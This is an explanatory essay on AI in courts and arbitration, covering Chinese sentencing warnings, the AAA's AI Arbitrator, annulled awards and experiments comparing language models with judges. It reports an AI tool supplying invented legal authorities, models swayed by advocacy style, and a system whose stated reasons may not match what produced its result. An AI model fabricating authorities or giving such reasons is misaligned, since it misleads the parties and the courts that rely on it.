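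In *AI-assisted courts*, a doctoral thesis on trial efficiency, Lou (2025) attributes the gains from AI-assisted court reforms to better processes and reallocated resources, and finds that the reforms did not increase judges' workload. But faster judgments may still be worse. To find out, researchers would need to compare sentences, which side won and how often appeals succeeded in similar cases decided with and without the AI system.

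Outsiders also have fewer judgments to study than before. Yicai reports that Chinese courts published 19.2 million judgments online in 2020 but only about 5 million in 2023, before the number rose again to almost 11 million in 2025. Liu wants courts to publish every judgment so that the public can check their work. Even then, researchers could not isolate the effects of AI without knowing which judgments involved it.

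The national rollout has gone ahead anyway. By March 2026, 23 courts in 11 provinces were testing the Shenzhen system, according to Kazinform's *ИИ вдвое повысил эффективность судей в Китае*. The Supreme People's Court has built the system's functions into a national case-handling platform. In its work report that month, the court called for "active and prudent" development and repeated that AI may only assist. It issued another opinion on AI in September, but the National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes* (2026) describes it as guidance on deciding disputes about AI, such as voice cloning and self-driving car cases.

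### How a warning can steer a judge

A judge who receives a deviation warning can still sign her draft, but the people who read her explanation may influence her career. *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因* (Fan Chuanming, 2025) explains that supervision by court presidents and division heads links the quality and efficiency of a judge's cases to personnel management. Fan's *被敞视的法官* (2025) argues that these supervisors used to check cases mainly before and after the trial, but digital systems now let them follow a case throughout. One provincial high court described the change to Luo as a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

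If the judge who drafted eight months for the theft keeps that sentence when the software predicted fourteen, she has to justify it to her superiors. If it later proves wrong, she will have ignored a recorded warning, and Chinese judges answer for the quality of their cases for life. If she raises the sentence to twelve months, the alert may disappear and nobody will ask her to explain the change. Either way she has made the final decision, as the 2022 opinion requires. Sprick warns that judges may find it comforting to have AI "share responsibility" in difficult cases. A rule that makes the judge alone responsible can increase that temptation.

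Under *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge must give reasons for a sentence besides the risk score, whether or not she agrees with the score. In the Chinese systems Luo describes, a judge must explain her decision to her superiors only when she disagrees with the software, so agreeing is less work.

Another objection is political. Sprick notes that marketing material for Faxin, the Supreme People's Court's language model, promises a "correct political orientation". In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues caution that growing interest in government by algorithm could be tied to attacks on judicial authority. Luo thinks that judicial independence disappeared from China's agenda long ago, but that judges are now losing discretion in routine cases too.

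### Consistency and local influence

The argument for warnings is that a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. In *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (2021), Wu Yuhao examined nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The identity of the judge explained 5 to 11 per cent of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to their colleagues' collective practice, but a small number departed from it significantly, some for several offences.

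Those findings support checking a few judges more than issuing an alert on every unusual draft. A single light sentence may reflect facts the software missed, such as a defendant who stole to feed a child. Unusual facts are a much less likely explanation if a judge is consistently lenient across hundreds of cases and several offences. Checking for such patterns would also let a judge depart from the norm in a single case without having to explain herself first.

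Uniform sentencing can also be unfair. Jiang and Sun found that differences in the seriousness of crimes and other legal factors caused most regional gaps in sentencing, while judges' discretion had a limited effect. Judges in richer areas also treated the same sum of money as less harmful. Jiang and Sun suggest adjusting the sums for local economic conditions, since a system that ignored those conditions could flag judges for reasonable differences. Wang (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路*, likewise argues that a precise prediction does not necessarily produce a just sentence, and worries that technical assistance could become control.

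Supporters also expect AI to protect courts from outside pressure. *Integrating artificial intelligence in the justice system* (Svetlicinii, 2022), a commentary for China's state broadcaster CGTN, lists protection from corruption and other undue influence among the purposes of the 2022 opinion. If a local official persuaded a judge to give the official's friend an unusually light sentence, a warning could help because the judge would have to explain the sentence to someone else. Its effect would depend on who received the explanation. A higher court might uncover the favour, but the judge's own court president might have passed on the official's request.

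## An AI arbitrator that parties agree to

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to let a private adjudicator decide it. They can choose the arbitrator and the procedure. Courts enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award, with very little review.

An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, so the parties may be able to let an AI decide their case, which Italy's Article 15 and China's 2022 opinion forbid in public courts. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, suggested in an April 2026 lecture that AI might spread in private adjudication before it does in courts, according to UChicago News. The clearest test so far is the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US non-profit that has administered arbitrations since 1926.

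### From claim to signed award

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. At first, it took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without witnesses (AAA, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AAA had trained the software on more than 1,500 of its construction awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). By early December 2026, the AAA also offered it for commercial disputes.

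Suppose a roofer says a building contractor owes her $60,000, and the contractor replies that she finished the roof late. Under the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, the roofer files a short account of the dispute online and pays $2,500. This covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor has ten business days to agree to the process. If he refuses, the AAA refunds her fee. It also moves the case to its ordinary procedure if their contract provides for AAA arbitration.

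If he agrees, she has ten business days to submit her statement, evidence and legal authorities. He then has ten to respond, and she has ten to reply. Neither the software nor the human arbitrator may consider anything outside these submissions. The software also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, and picks another if a party objects on grounds such as bias.

The software then builds up the award in stages, which the AAA describes on its product page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*:

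| What the software produces | Who can respond to it |
|---|---|
| Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties, who can correct them |
| A summary of the whole case, with a timeline | The parties, whose comments go to the human arbitrator |
| Summaries of the key issues | The human arbitrator, who can edit them |
| An analysis of each key issue | The human arbitrator, who can give feedback |
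| A draft award with brief reasons | The human arbitrator, who can approve, edit or rewrite any part |

The parties never see the analysis or the draft award. If the summary leaves out an email in which the contractor gave the roofer two more weeks, the roofer can point this out. But the software might include the email and then misinterpret the contract as allowing extensions only by signed letter. She would discover that mistake only in the final award, and by then she may ask the arbitrator to correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. Parties to an ordinary arbitration don't usually see a draft either, but the person who writes it has normally worked through the file first.

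The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says that its software does not decide cases and that a human always determines the outcome. But under its rules, both parties, by choosing the process, consent to have the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews and finalises. The original version, *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), described the human's task as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" that decision. The February version added "revising as needed".

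Whether this is decision support or delegation depends on how thoroughly the arbitrator checks the draft, and the rules set no minimum level of checking. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, unless the AAA extends the time.

### The savings the AAA claims

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims that its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and the time to an award by 20 to 25 per cent. It now calls these figures "early results", without giving a number of cases. Before the launch, the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave similar figures and attributed them to early testing. As of March 2026, the system had not yet produced an award, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

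Its other, more optimistic estimate is that a low-value case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 per cent, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*. The deadlines in the rules allow much longer. If there is no counterclaim and the roofer and the contractor use all their time, the case takes at least 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time allowed for comments on the summaries. The projected times are possible only if the parties file early.

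None of these figures measures the quality of the awards. Data on how often and how much human arbitrators change the draft would better show whether they are really deciding the cases.

### Arbitrators accused of delegating in secret

Parties who agree to the AAA's AI arbitrator know that software will draft their award. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing party alleged that an arbitrator in an ordinary AAA case had used AI without telling anyone. John LaPaglia, a customer of Valve's online game store, Steam, had brought antitrust and warranty claims. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard the case over ten days in December 2024, received the final briefs on 23 December and rejected every claim on 7 January 2025 (Esports Legal News, 2025).

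In April, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He argued that Saydah had exceeded his powers by outsourcing the decision to AI. Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* reports LaPaglia's allegations that Saydah had mentioned using AI to write articles and had wanted to decide quickly because of a planned trip to the Galápagos Islands.

That is weak support for the claim. Reynolds reports in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* that the award ran to 29 pages, so Saydah needed to write about two pages a day. After a ten-day hearing, an arbitrator may already know most of what he wants to write.

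The court dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 without deciding whether Saydah had used AI or whether that would have mattered. The court lacked jurisdiction because the case raised no question of federal law and the sum in dispute was below the $75,000 required in federal cases between citizens of different states (Bloomberg Government, *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, 2026).

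A Quebec court did rule on the question on 22 April 2026, in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. A clinic had claimed C$1.225 million from a health authority, and the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the clinic had missed a 90-day deadline. Every legal authority in his award was invented, including three court decisions and an article attributed to a real professor. The court inferred from this, without expert evidence, that he had probably delegated his decision to AI, and annulled the award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

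Jeanniot told the trade journal Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool for more authorities, which he did not check. If so, he had made up his mind before using AI, like the Colombian judge whose ruling survived. But the Colombian judge had already cited real law for his result, while Jeanniot's award had no legal support left once the court removed the invented authorities. The Quebec court accepted that a reasoned award might stand if the use of AI was "minimal or peripheral". A court can apply that test by reading the award, without establishing what the arbitrator was thinking.

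Other courts might have upheld the award. In England, a party must show that the irregularity caused substantial injustice, so the challenge could fail if the deadline barred the claim anyway. US courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubts an invented citation alone would overturn an award there.

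### Would a court enforce an award made wholly by AI?

The US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce arbitration awards except on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding her powers. Those powers depend on the agreement. If the roofer and the contractor hired a human arbitrator and she let a chatbot decide, she did something they had not authorised. That objection mostly does not apply if they agreed in writing that software alone would decide.

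Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, notes that the Act generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which may include an agreement to use AI. But she considers enforcement questionable if no human approves the award. The Act does not clearly define arbitration, and the Supreme Court has described it as involving a neutral third party, so a judge would have to decide whether a program can be one. If it can't, the winner might still sue the loser for breach of contract, but couldn't use the Act's quick route to a court judgment.

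The AAA avoids this problem by having a human arbitrator sign the decision. An arbitrator who signed the draft without reading it would create a different problem, because the parties agreed to have a human review the decision. The loser could argue, as LaPaglia did, that the arbitrator had exceeded her powers. But under the AAA's rules, the parties also agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff to testify, and the AAA decides which stored case documents are too confidential to release. The loser might therefore be unable to prove that the arbitrator hadn't read the draft, even if it were true.

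Enforcement abroad usually depends on the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which courts enforce awards made in other countries. The Convention does not expressly require a human arbitrator. Article V lets a court refuse enforcement if the tribunal or procedure departed from the parties' agreement, but that ground would not apply to an AI tribunal they had chosen. A court may also refuse if a court in the country where the arbitration was legally based has annulled the award, or if enforcement would violate public policy in the enforcing court's own country.

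The answer could therefore differ between countries. In France, only a natural person may serve as an arbitrator, and Mayer Brown thinks a French court could annul an award that AI had actually decided. The French rule is in the provisions on domestic arbitration, so its effect on international cases is less certain. Two companies that wanted an AI-only award could base their arbitration in a country without such a rule, but they couldn't be sure that a court elsewhere would enforce the award.

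California's legislature has tried to settle the matter with Senate Bill 574, which it approved on 1 September 2026 and sent to the governor, according to Internet For Lawyers' *California Passes Law Governing Attorney Use of Generative AI* (2026). While the bill was pending, the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, quoted text that barred arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, and thought this would make the AAA's system virtually unusable. The AAA could answer that its human arbitrators make the decisions, but the words "preliminary decision" in its rules weaken that defence. Horton warns that a complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, which overrides state laws that interfere with arbitration's basic features.

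### A builder's consent and a consumer's

If consent justifies using AI to decide a case, it matters how the parties gave it. When the AAA asks the contractor to agree, he already knows what the dispute is about and how much is at stake. He can get advice, and if he refuses, he will still get a human arbitrator under the ordinary procedure. His agreement shows that he prefers the AI process, at least for this case.

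A consumer who clicks to accept a shop's standard terms hasn't made that choice. She has no dispute yet, can't change the terms and probably won't read them. If the terms require AI arbitration, she may be giving up any right she has to a human tribunal without knowing it.

Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can agree to the AAA's AI process before a dispute arises. Under the current rules, if a respondent does not agree to it when the claim arrives, the case goes to the ordinary procedure. But the rules do not specify whether a respondent who accepted the AI process in an earlier contract can still refuse it. This will matter more if the AAA extends the system to consumer and employment disputes, as it expects to. Lawyers who represent workers already think employment arbitration favours employers.

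Businesses can also learn more than consumers about how the system is likely to decide. In March 2026, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator, which applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's account of a dispute and returns a non-binding decision. A retailer with hundreds of similar complaints could test some of them before writing AI arbitration into its terms. A customer with one complaint has much less reason to pay for a test, and she accepted the terms before the complaint arose.

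The argument for AI arbitration is that a cheap process might give people with small claims a decision they could not otherwise afford. The present system costs $2,500 a claim, which is too much for someone with a faulty $400 phone. A lower fee might make a decision affordable for her. Her agreement would be much more like the contractor's if she were asked for it after the phone broke and could choose a human arbitrator at the same price.

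### The Estonian robot judge that never existed

People sued in a public court usually have no such choice, which is partly why a story about Estonia drew so much attention. In March 2019, *Wired* reported that the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for a backlog of small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) was among the articles that repeated it.

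On 16 February 2022, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*. The ministry said it was not developing AI to replace human judges in small claims or any other court procedure, and denied that the Estonian public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition" for one.

Estonia had partly automated its order for payment procedure, a simple debt-collection process that one department of one courthouse handles. About half of the country's civil cases went through it. Court officials ran the procedure, while software tracked deadlines and generated and sent the documents, which needed no signature. The ministry planned to automate it further. It also had two machine learning projects, one to transcribe hearings and the other to remove names and other identifying details from judgments.

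A payment order is much easier to automate than the roofer's claim. The creditor states what is owed and the court orders payment unless the debtor objects, so the software doesn't have to decide whose account is true. But a debtor may fail to object because the papers went to an old address. In 2022, the Estonian system still relied on manual checks of debtors' addresses.

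## Experiments comparing language models with judges

Researchers have tested language models on simulated cases that, unlike an uncontested payment order, require judgement about disputed facts or unclear law. Federal judges had already decided two of these cases in experiments, and the models mostly applied legal rules more strictly and uniformly than the judges. In other tests, a skilfully written brief or an irrelevant fact about a party could still influence the models' decisions.

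### One war crimes appeal, three groups of subjects

The first experiment began without AI. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked US federal judges to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The case was a slightly changed version of a real one from an international tribunal, and the judges had 55 minutes to decide it. The researchers wrote fictional briefs about a single legal issue that was easy to understand.

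The researchers varied whether the lower court's decision was consistent with an earlier ruling or at odds with it, and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic. Each judge saw only one of the four combinations, so comparing the groups would show which factors had influenced the judges.

The share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

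*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools in the same experiment. The students responded to the law and not to the defendant, while the judges did the opposite.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) then gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Like the students, it responded strongly to the precedent and not to sympathy. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked.

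The human sample was small, with about 16 judges for each defendant, so the gap between the two groups has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. The 45-point difference is unlikely to be chance alone, but the true figure could be from about 10 to 80 points. An effect of precedent as large as 30 points could also have gone undetected.

Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak. A judge may properly give a weak precedent little weight, so GPT-4o's strong response to it does not prove that the model applied the law better than the judges did.

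### Formalism and realism

Formalism is the view that judges decide cases, or should, by applying legal rules to the facts, regardless of how they feel about the parties or the result. The legal realists of the early twentieth century countered that experience, social context and a sense of fairness also shape judges' decisions, even if the published reasons mention only the law.

The judges in the war crimes experiment behaved much as a realist would expect, and GPT-4o behaved like a formalist. In a lecture reported by UChicago News, Eric Posner said this was because models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, without access to the motives behind them. The judges' written reasons illustrate this, since a model trained on them would learn to discuss precedent but not that the defendant's character had mattered.

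Following rules makes decisions predictable and treats likeable and unlikeable people the same. If the shopkeeper's claim over the damaged shopfront is sound, it shouldn't fail because the judge finds her rude. But a rule that works in most cases can produce a bad result in one its drafters did not foresee. Posner and Saran argue that this makes judges' apparent weakness a strength, in a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote in the August 2025 issue of the *ABI Journal*, a bankruptcy law magazine.

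Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge because it decided like a student, and few people think students judge better than professionals. This argument is weaker, because although students lack many skills that judges have, that doesn't mean every difference between them reflects a skill. The judges' sympathy concerned characteristics that the experiment treated as legally irrelevant, and they left it out of their reasons, where a losing party could have challenged it.

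Cynthia Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge and co-author of the magazine article, says she follows binding law even if it requires her to set a bad precedent. She may add a footnote regretting the result, urge the higher court to reconsider, or warn the lawyers beforehand that they would do better to settle. An experiment that records only which side won would classify her as a formalist and leave out these other responses.

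A model's formalism also depends on its instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments used short written scenarios and produced about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, while the human participants balanced the two.

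Asking the models to give reasons, or supplying precedents, changed little. Mentioning sympathy for a litigant in the prompt, or asking the model to predict what a judge would do, made the models somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. If a court used such a model to decide cases, whoever wrote its instructions could set how much fairness counted in every case. Human judges differ in how much weight they give fairness, and parties can argue about it in each case.

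### Choosing which state's law applies

In a second experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*) gave 61 federal judges a more technical question. The judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident, and had to choose whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the claim.

Some judges had to apply a rule, such as "apply the law of the place where the accident happened", which fixes the answer in advance. Others had to apply a standard, such as "apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute", which requires judgement. The experiment also varied which state's law the doctrine favoured and which party was more sympathetic, making eight versions.

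Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, or that rules constrained them more than standards did. They found no evidence that sympathy influenced the judges, so its strong effect in the war crimes case may not extend to other kinds of dispute.

Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro always chose the outcome the doctrine required, under both the rule and the standard, but some other models did not always do so. The human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made factual or legal errors, according to UChicago News.

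The setting favoured the models. Norton says she reads the briefs, does her own research and discusses the issues with her law clerks before she decides, which is hard to do in 50 minutes. The comparison of consistency is also uneven, because it sets repeated answers from one system, GPT-5, against answers from 61 judges with different training and experience. It would be fairer to compare the spread among judges with the spread among different models, some of which also departed from the doctrine.

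The progress from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggests that newer models will follow doctrine at least as closely. But their training data may include the published experiments. If a model recognises the case, its answers will be a poorer guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

### Agreement with doctrine, with other judges and with the right answer

*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error but accepts that some departures may not be mistakes, because a standard gives the judge discretion. If two states both have a substantial connection with an accident, a judge who picks the less obvious one may have weighed the connections differently, but her choice would still count as an error in the experiment.

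Sentencing makes the problem harder, because the law often allows a wide range of sentences. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark, though it acknowledged that nobody knows the correct sentence. All the models it tested came closer to that average than the judges did. The paper therefore suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

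Closeness to the judges' average measures consistency, and, as with China's sentencing warnings, a consistent sentence can still be wrong. Suppose three judges give a burglar 6, 12 and 18 months. A program that always answers 12 months has no error by this measure, while the judges are off by 4 months on average. But if only the first judge noticed that the burglar had returned the goods, 6 months may be the right sentence.

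### How far a better advocate can move a model

When experts disagree on a legal question, there is no agreed answer to test a model against, but researchers can still check whether the model's decision depends on who argued the case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this with 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In each, at least one of the original judges had dissented.

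Suttle and Lillis used GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as advocates. Each model wrote arguments for both sides of every case, for a combined total of 1,200 arguments. For each trial, Suttle and Lillis drew one argument per side, from different advocates, and asked a model acting as judge to name the winner. They tested 20 judge configurations, covering larger and smaller models, each with more or less reasoning. The judges included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5-nano, and versions of Qwen3 and Mistral.

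Since the advocates were assigned to sides at random, each should win half its cases before a judge whose decisions do not depend on advocacy. Persuadability is the distance from that half:

persuadability = |wins by advocate A − wins by advocate B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 of 100 trials and B wins 25, the result is 0.25. The scale runs from 0, where the advocate makes no difference, to 0.5, where the same advocate always wins.

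Every configuration could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63 per cent of trials before GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning and about 90 per cent before DeepSeek V3.1 without reasoning. Before the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it won 66 to 79 per cent.

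A low score isn't always good, because judges are supposed to listen to argument, and hearings would be pointless if they never changed their minds. Suttle and Lillis also point out that a model can score low because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and picks a winner by chance or by which side it read first. Their further tests suggest this happens with at least some models. GPT-5-nano may therefore have been the hardest to sway because it was the worst at judging the arguments.

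A better advocate may win by raising points the other side missed, which teaches the judge something, or by presenting the same points more attractively, which makes the result depend on style. To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case in half of the setups. If weaker advocates were losing because they missed points, the summary should have helped them catch up. For the larger judge models, average persuadability changed little, which suggests that presentation mattered, though weak advocates might also have used the summary poorly.

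The main experiment had no human judges, so it can't show whether they would be easier or harder to sway than the models. Good lawyers presumably help their clients in ordinary courts too. But if the shopkeeper wrote her brief with a free chatbot and the delivery company used the best model available, a court that relied on one of these AI judges could give the company an advantage unrelated to the accident.

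A newer model might resist weak arguments better, though advocates will also have newer models. Earlier research found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade, and the large closed models in this experiment were less persuadable than the large open ones. But more reasoning did not consistently help. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly less persuadable on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite more persuadable.

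### What counts as reasonable

The van driver was careless if he did not take reasonable care, and a jury often decides that question. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about what is reasonable to 500 people and 26 models. The models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The answers were numbers, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take, how many days the government can detain an immigrant before removal, or how many months an employer can stop a former employee from working for a competitor.

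About half of the people estimated a reasonable amount and the rest an ideal one. The models estimated only reasonable amounts, answering each question 20 times. Their answers often fell within the human range but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers also tended to favour government and corporations more than people's answers did, and were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues call these patterns suggestive and want more research to confirm them.

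*The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) is cited as early evidence that models reflect some of the concepts people use in legal judgements. A model could reflect those concepts and still be a poor replacement for a jury. Twelve jurors may disagree about how fast a driver can reasonably reverse past a shop, and they have to discuss it, whereas twelve runs of one model may give nearly the same speed, so their agreement adds little support for the answer. If the model's answer is biased towards companies, every shopkeeper who sues one faces the same bias.

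The researchers told the models to answer without reasoning and gave them almost no facts. People often ask chatbots questions this way, but a court would not present a case like this. A newer model with time to reason and a full case file might give more varied answers. Or it might give more uniform ones, since developers train many models on overlapping data and with similar methods.

### Sympathy for victims and respect for status

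GPT-4o ignored sympathy in the war crimes case, but other irrelevant facts can influence models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Sierra Liu, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of ChatGPT 5, Instant and Thinking. Liu, the sole author, is at a New Jersey high school. She changed one detail at a time in short scenarios, aimed for ten valid answers per model, and compared the average answers with results from earlier studies of people.

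| Detail changed | Effect on people in earlier studies | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|
| Someone breaks a student's iPad | Her moral character rises 0.5 points on a 9-point scale | Rises 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| An assault victim had at first consented to intimacy | Her moral character falls 0.9 points | No change in the two models with a result |
| The company that discriminated is prestigious | Damages are 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3 times as high |
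| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence is 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to about a year longer |
| The expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | Likelihood of a death sentence rises 1.5 points on a 10-point scale | Rises 0.1 to 0.6 points |

The models thus favoured victims at least as much as people did, but were mostly less influenced by the prestige of a company or an expert. The result about consent is weak because both models with a result gave the victim the maximum score of 9 in each version, which may have hidden a small difference. The comparisons with people are also rough, because Liu altered the scenarios to keep the models from recognising them.

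The averages don't show how much individual answers varied. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded anything from $20 million to $325 million in the discrimination case. These models were far less consistent than GPT-5 was in the choice-of-law case, where it had two options and a doctrine to apply, whereas nothing in the discrimination scenario fixed the amount of damages. Newer models may vary less, but they may also refuse more or fewer cases, which matters because Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer in the doctor and expert witness scenarios.

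Experiments with models as jurors found similar problems. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided sexual assault cases more consistently than people and convicted less readily, but shared some of their biases. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, a manuscript, reports bias particularly against white defendants and in cases with multiple accusations. Those models are older than the ones Liu tested, so current systems may not share their particular biases.

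### What a real trial would add

All of these experiments gave the model a written account, usually a short one, and none had a live witness. At a trial of the van case, the neighbour might hesitate when the company's lawyer asked how far away he was standing, or correct himself after seeing the video. A judge would have to decide whether the hesitation meant anything. People often judge demeanour badly, so a model that ignored it might do better, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

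Most of the scenarios also supplied the facts, whereas a real court has to find them in a contested record. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this fact-finding. In 100 Chinese civil cases, models played the judge and both parties, and presented and disputed evidence before the judgment. With Kimi-K2.5 as judge, the quality score was 5.19, compared with 5.11 when the model wrote a judgment directly from the facts. DeepSeek and GLM models gained more, about 0.3 points each. The models still had difficulty with sums of money.

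Kimi-K2.5 also scored each result by comparing it with the real judgment, so in the main test it was scoring its own output. In a further test on 30 cases, which may be more useful to courts, Chen and colleagues kept the same judge model but replaced the model that summarised earlier stages of the trial. With a weaker summariser, Qwen3-32B, the score fell from 5.47 to 5.07. A good model can therefore reach a worse decision because another model left something out of the summary.

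None of the experiments had parties tailor their filings to the model that would judge them. Suttle and Lillis's advocates tried to be convincing, but every judge model received the same arguments. A company with hundreds of claims and access to the court's model could privately test thousands of versions of a brief on it, which nobody could do with a human judge. It could then keep the version that won most often and reuse its phrasing in the next case.

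None of the decisions had real consequences. The federal judges knew that no defendant would go to prison because of what they wrote in 55 minutes and that no higher court would review it. With a real defendant in front of them, they might have given the precedent more attention or felt more sympathy.

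## Why a human should answer for the decision, and the case against

Many lawyers would object to letting a future model decide cases even if it beat judges in experiments with real consequences. Some of their objections are about the quality of its decisions, and would weaken as models improved. Others are about who may use a court's power over people, a question that test scores can't settle.

### The right to an independent tribunal

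Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty most countries have joined, entitles everyone to a fair hearing before a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights grants a similar right. Neither article specifies that the tribunal must be human, and their drafters had little reason to do so in the mid-twentieth century.

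In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Margaret Satterthwaite (2025) reads that requirement into Article 14. She is the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, and her views carry weight but do not bind states. She does not spell out a full argument, but one can be built from her report. An independent tribunal must be free of improper outside influence, direct or indirect. Whoever designs, trains and updates an AI tool influences every decision it makes, and may be a government or a company with an interest in the cases. A court that hands its decisions to such a tool is therefore not independent.

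This argument rules out control by outsiders, but not the use of machines. A judiciary that built and ran its own model might satisfy it, and Satterthwaite wants judges to decide which tools courts adopt. She needs a further premise to show that the tribunal must be human. Judges she consulted suggested several, including the dignity of a criminal defendant and the human understanding that family cases require. The legal scholar Shany (2023) treats the right to a human decision as a possible new human right. He would assess the case for it on the moral claims behind it, the analysis of the problem and the breadth of political support.

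If Satterthwaite is right, a state could not reserve human judges for important cases, because the UN's Human Rights Committee treats the right to such a tribunal as absolute. She accepts this consequence, arguing that people who bring small claims may depend heavily on the money and should not have to give up a human decision to get it.

### Oath, appeal and honest reasons

In a speech reported by Business Standard, Chandrachud, India's former chief justice, argues that the decision and its reasons must belong to the judge. In his view, deciding a case is an exercise of public power, and only someone who has sworn an oath, gives reasons and remains accountable through appeals should do it. A language model has taken no oath and cannot explain itself to a higher court.

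The law professor Eugene Volokh rejects the premise about oaths in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He sees an oath as a means to fair, sound and efficient decisions, so it adds nothing if a program produces them more reliably. Appeals are also less personal than Chandrachud suggests. An appeal court usually examines the ruling and the record without questioning the judge, and could review a machine's ruling the same way.

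But an oath also gives the state someone to hold to account. India's Supreme Court treated a judge's reliance on invented rulings as misconduct, a finding that makes sense only for a person. A court can switch off a faulty program, but that leaves nobody answerable for the decisions it has already made.

A related argument is about honesty. The losing party is entitled to know why she lost. If a system picks a result and then writes the most persuasive defence of it, she may not learn why, because the defence need not match what produced the result. Such a defence would not fulfil a court's duty to explain its decision.

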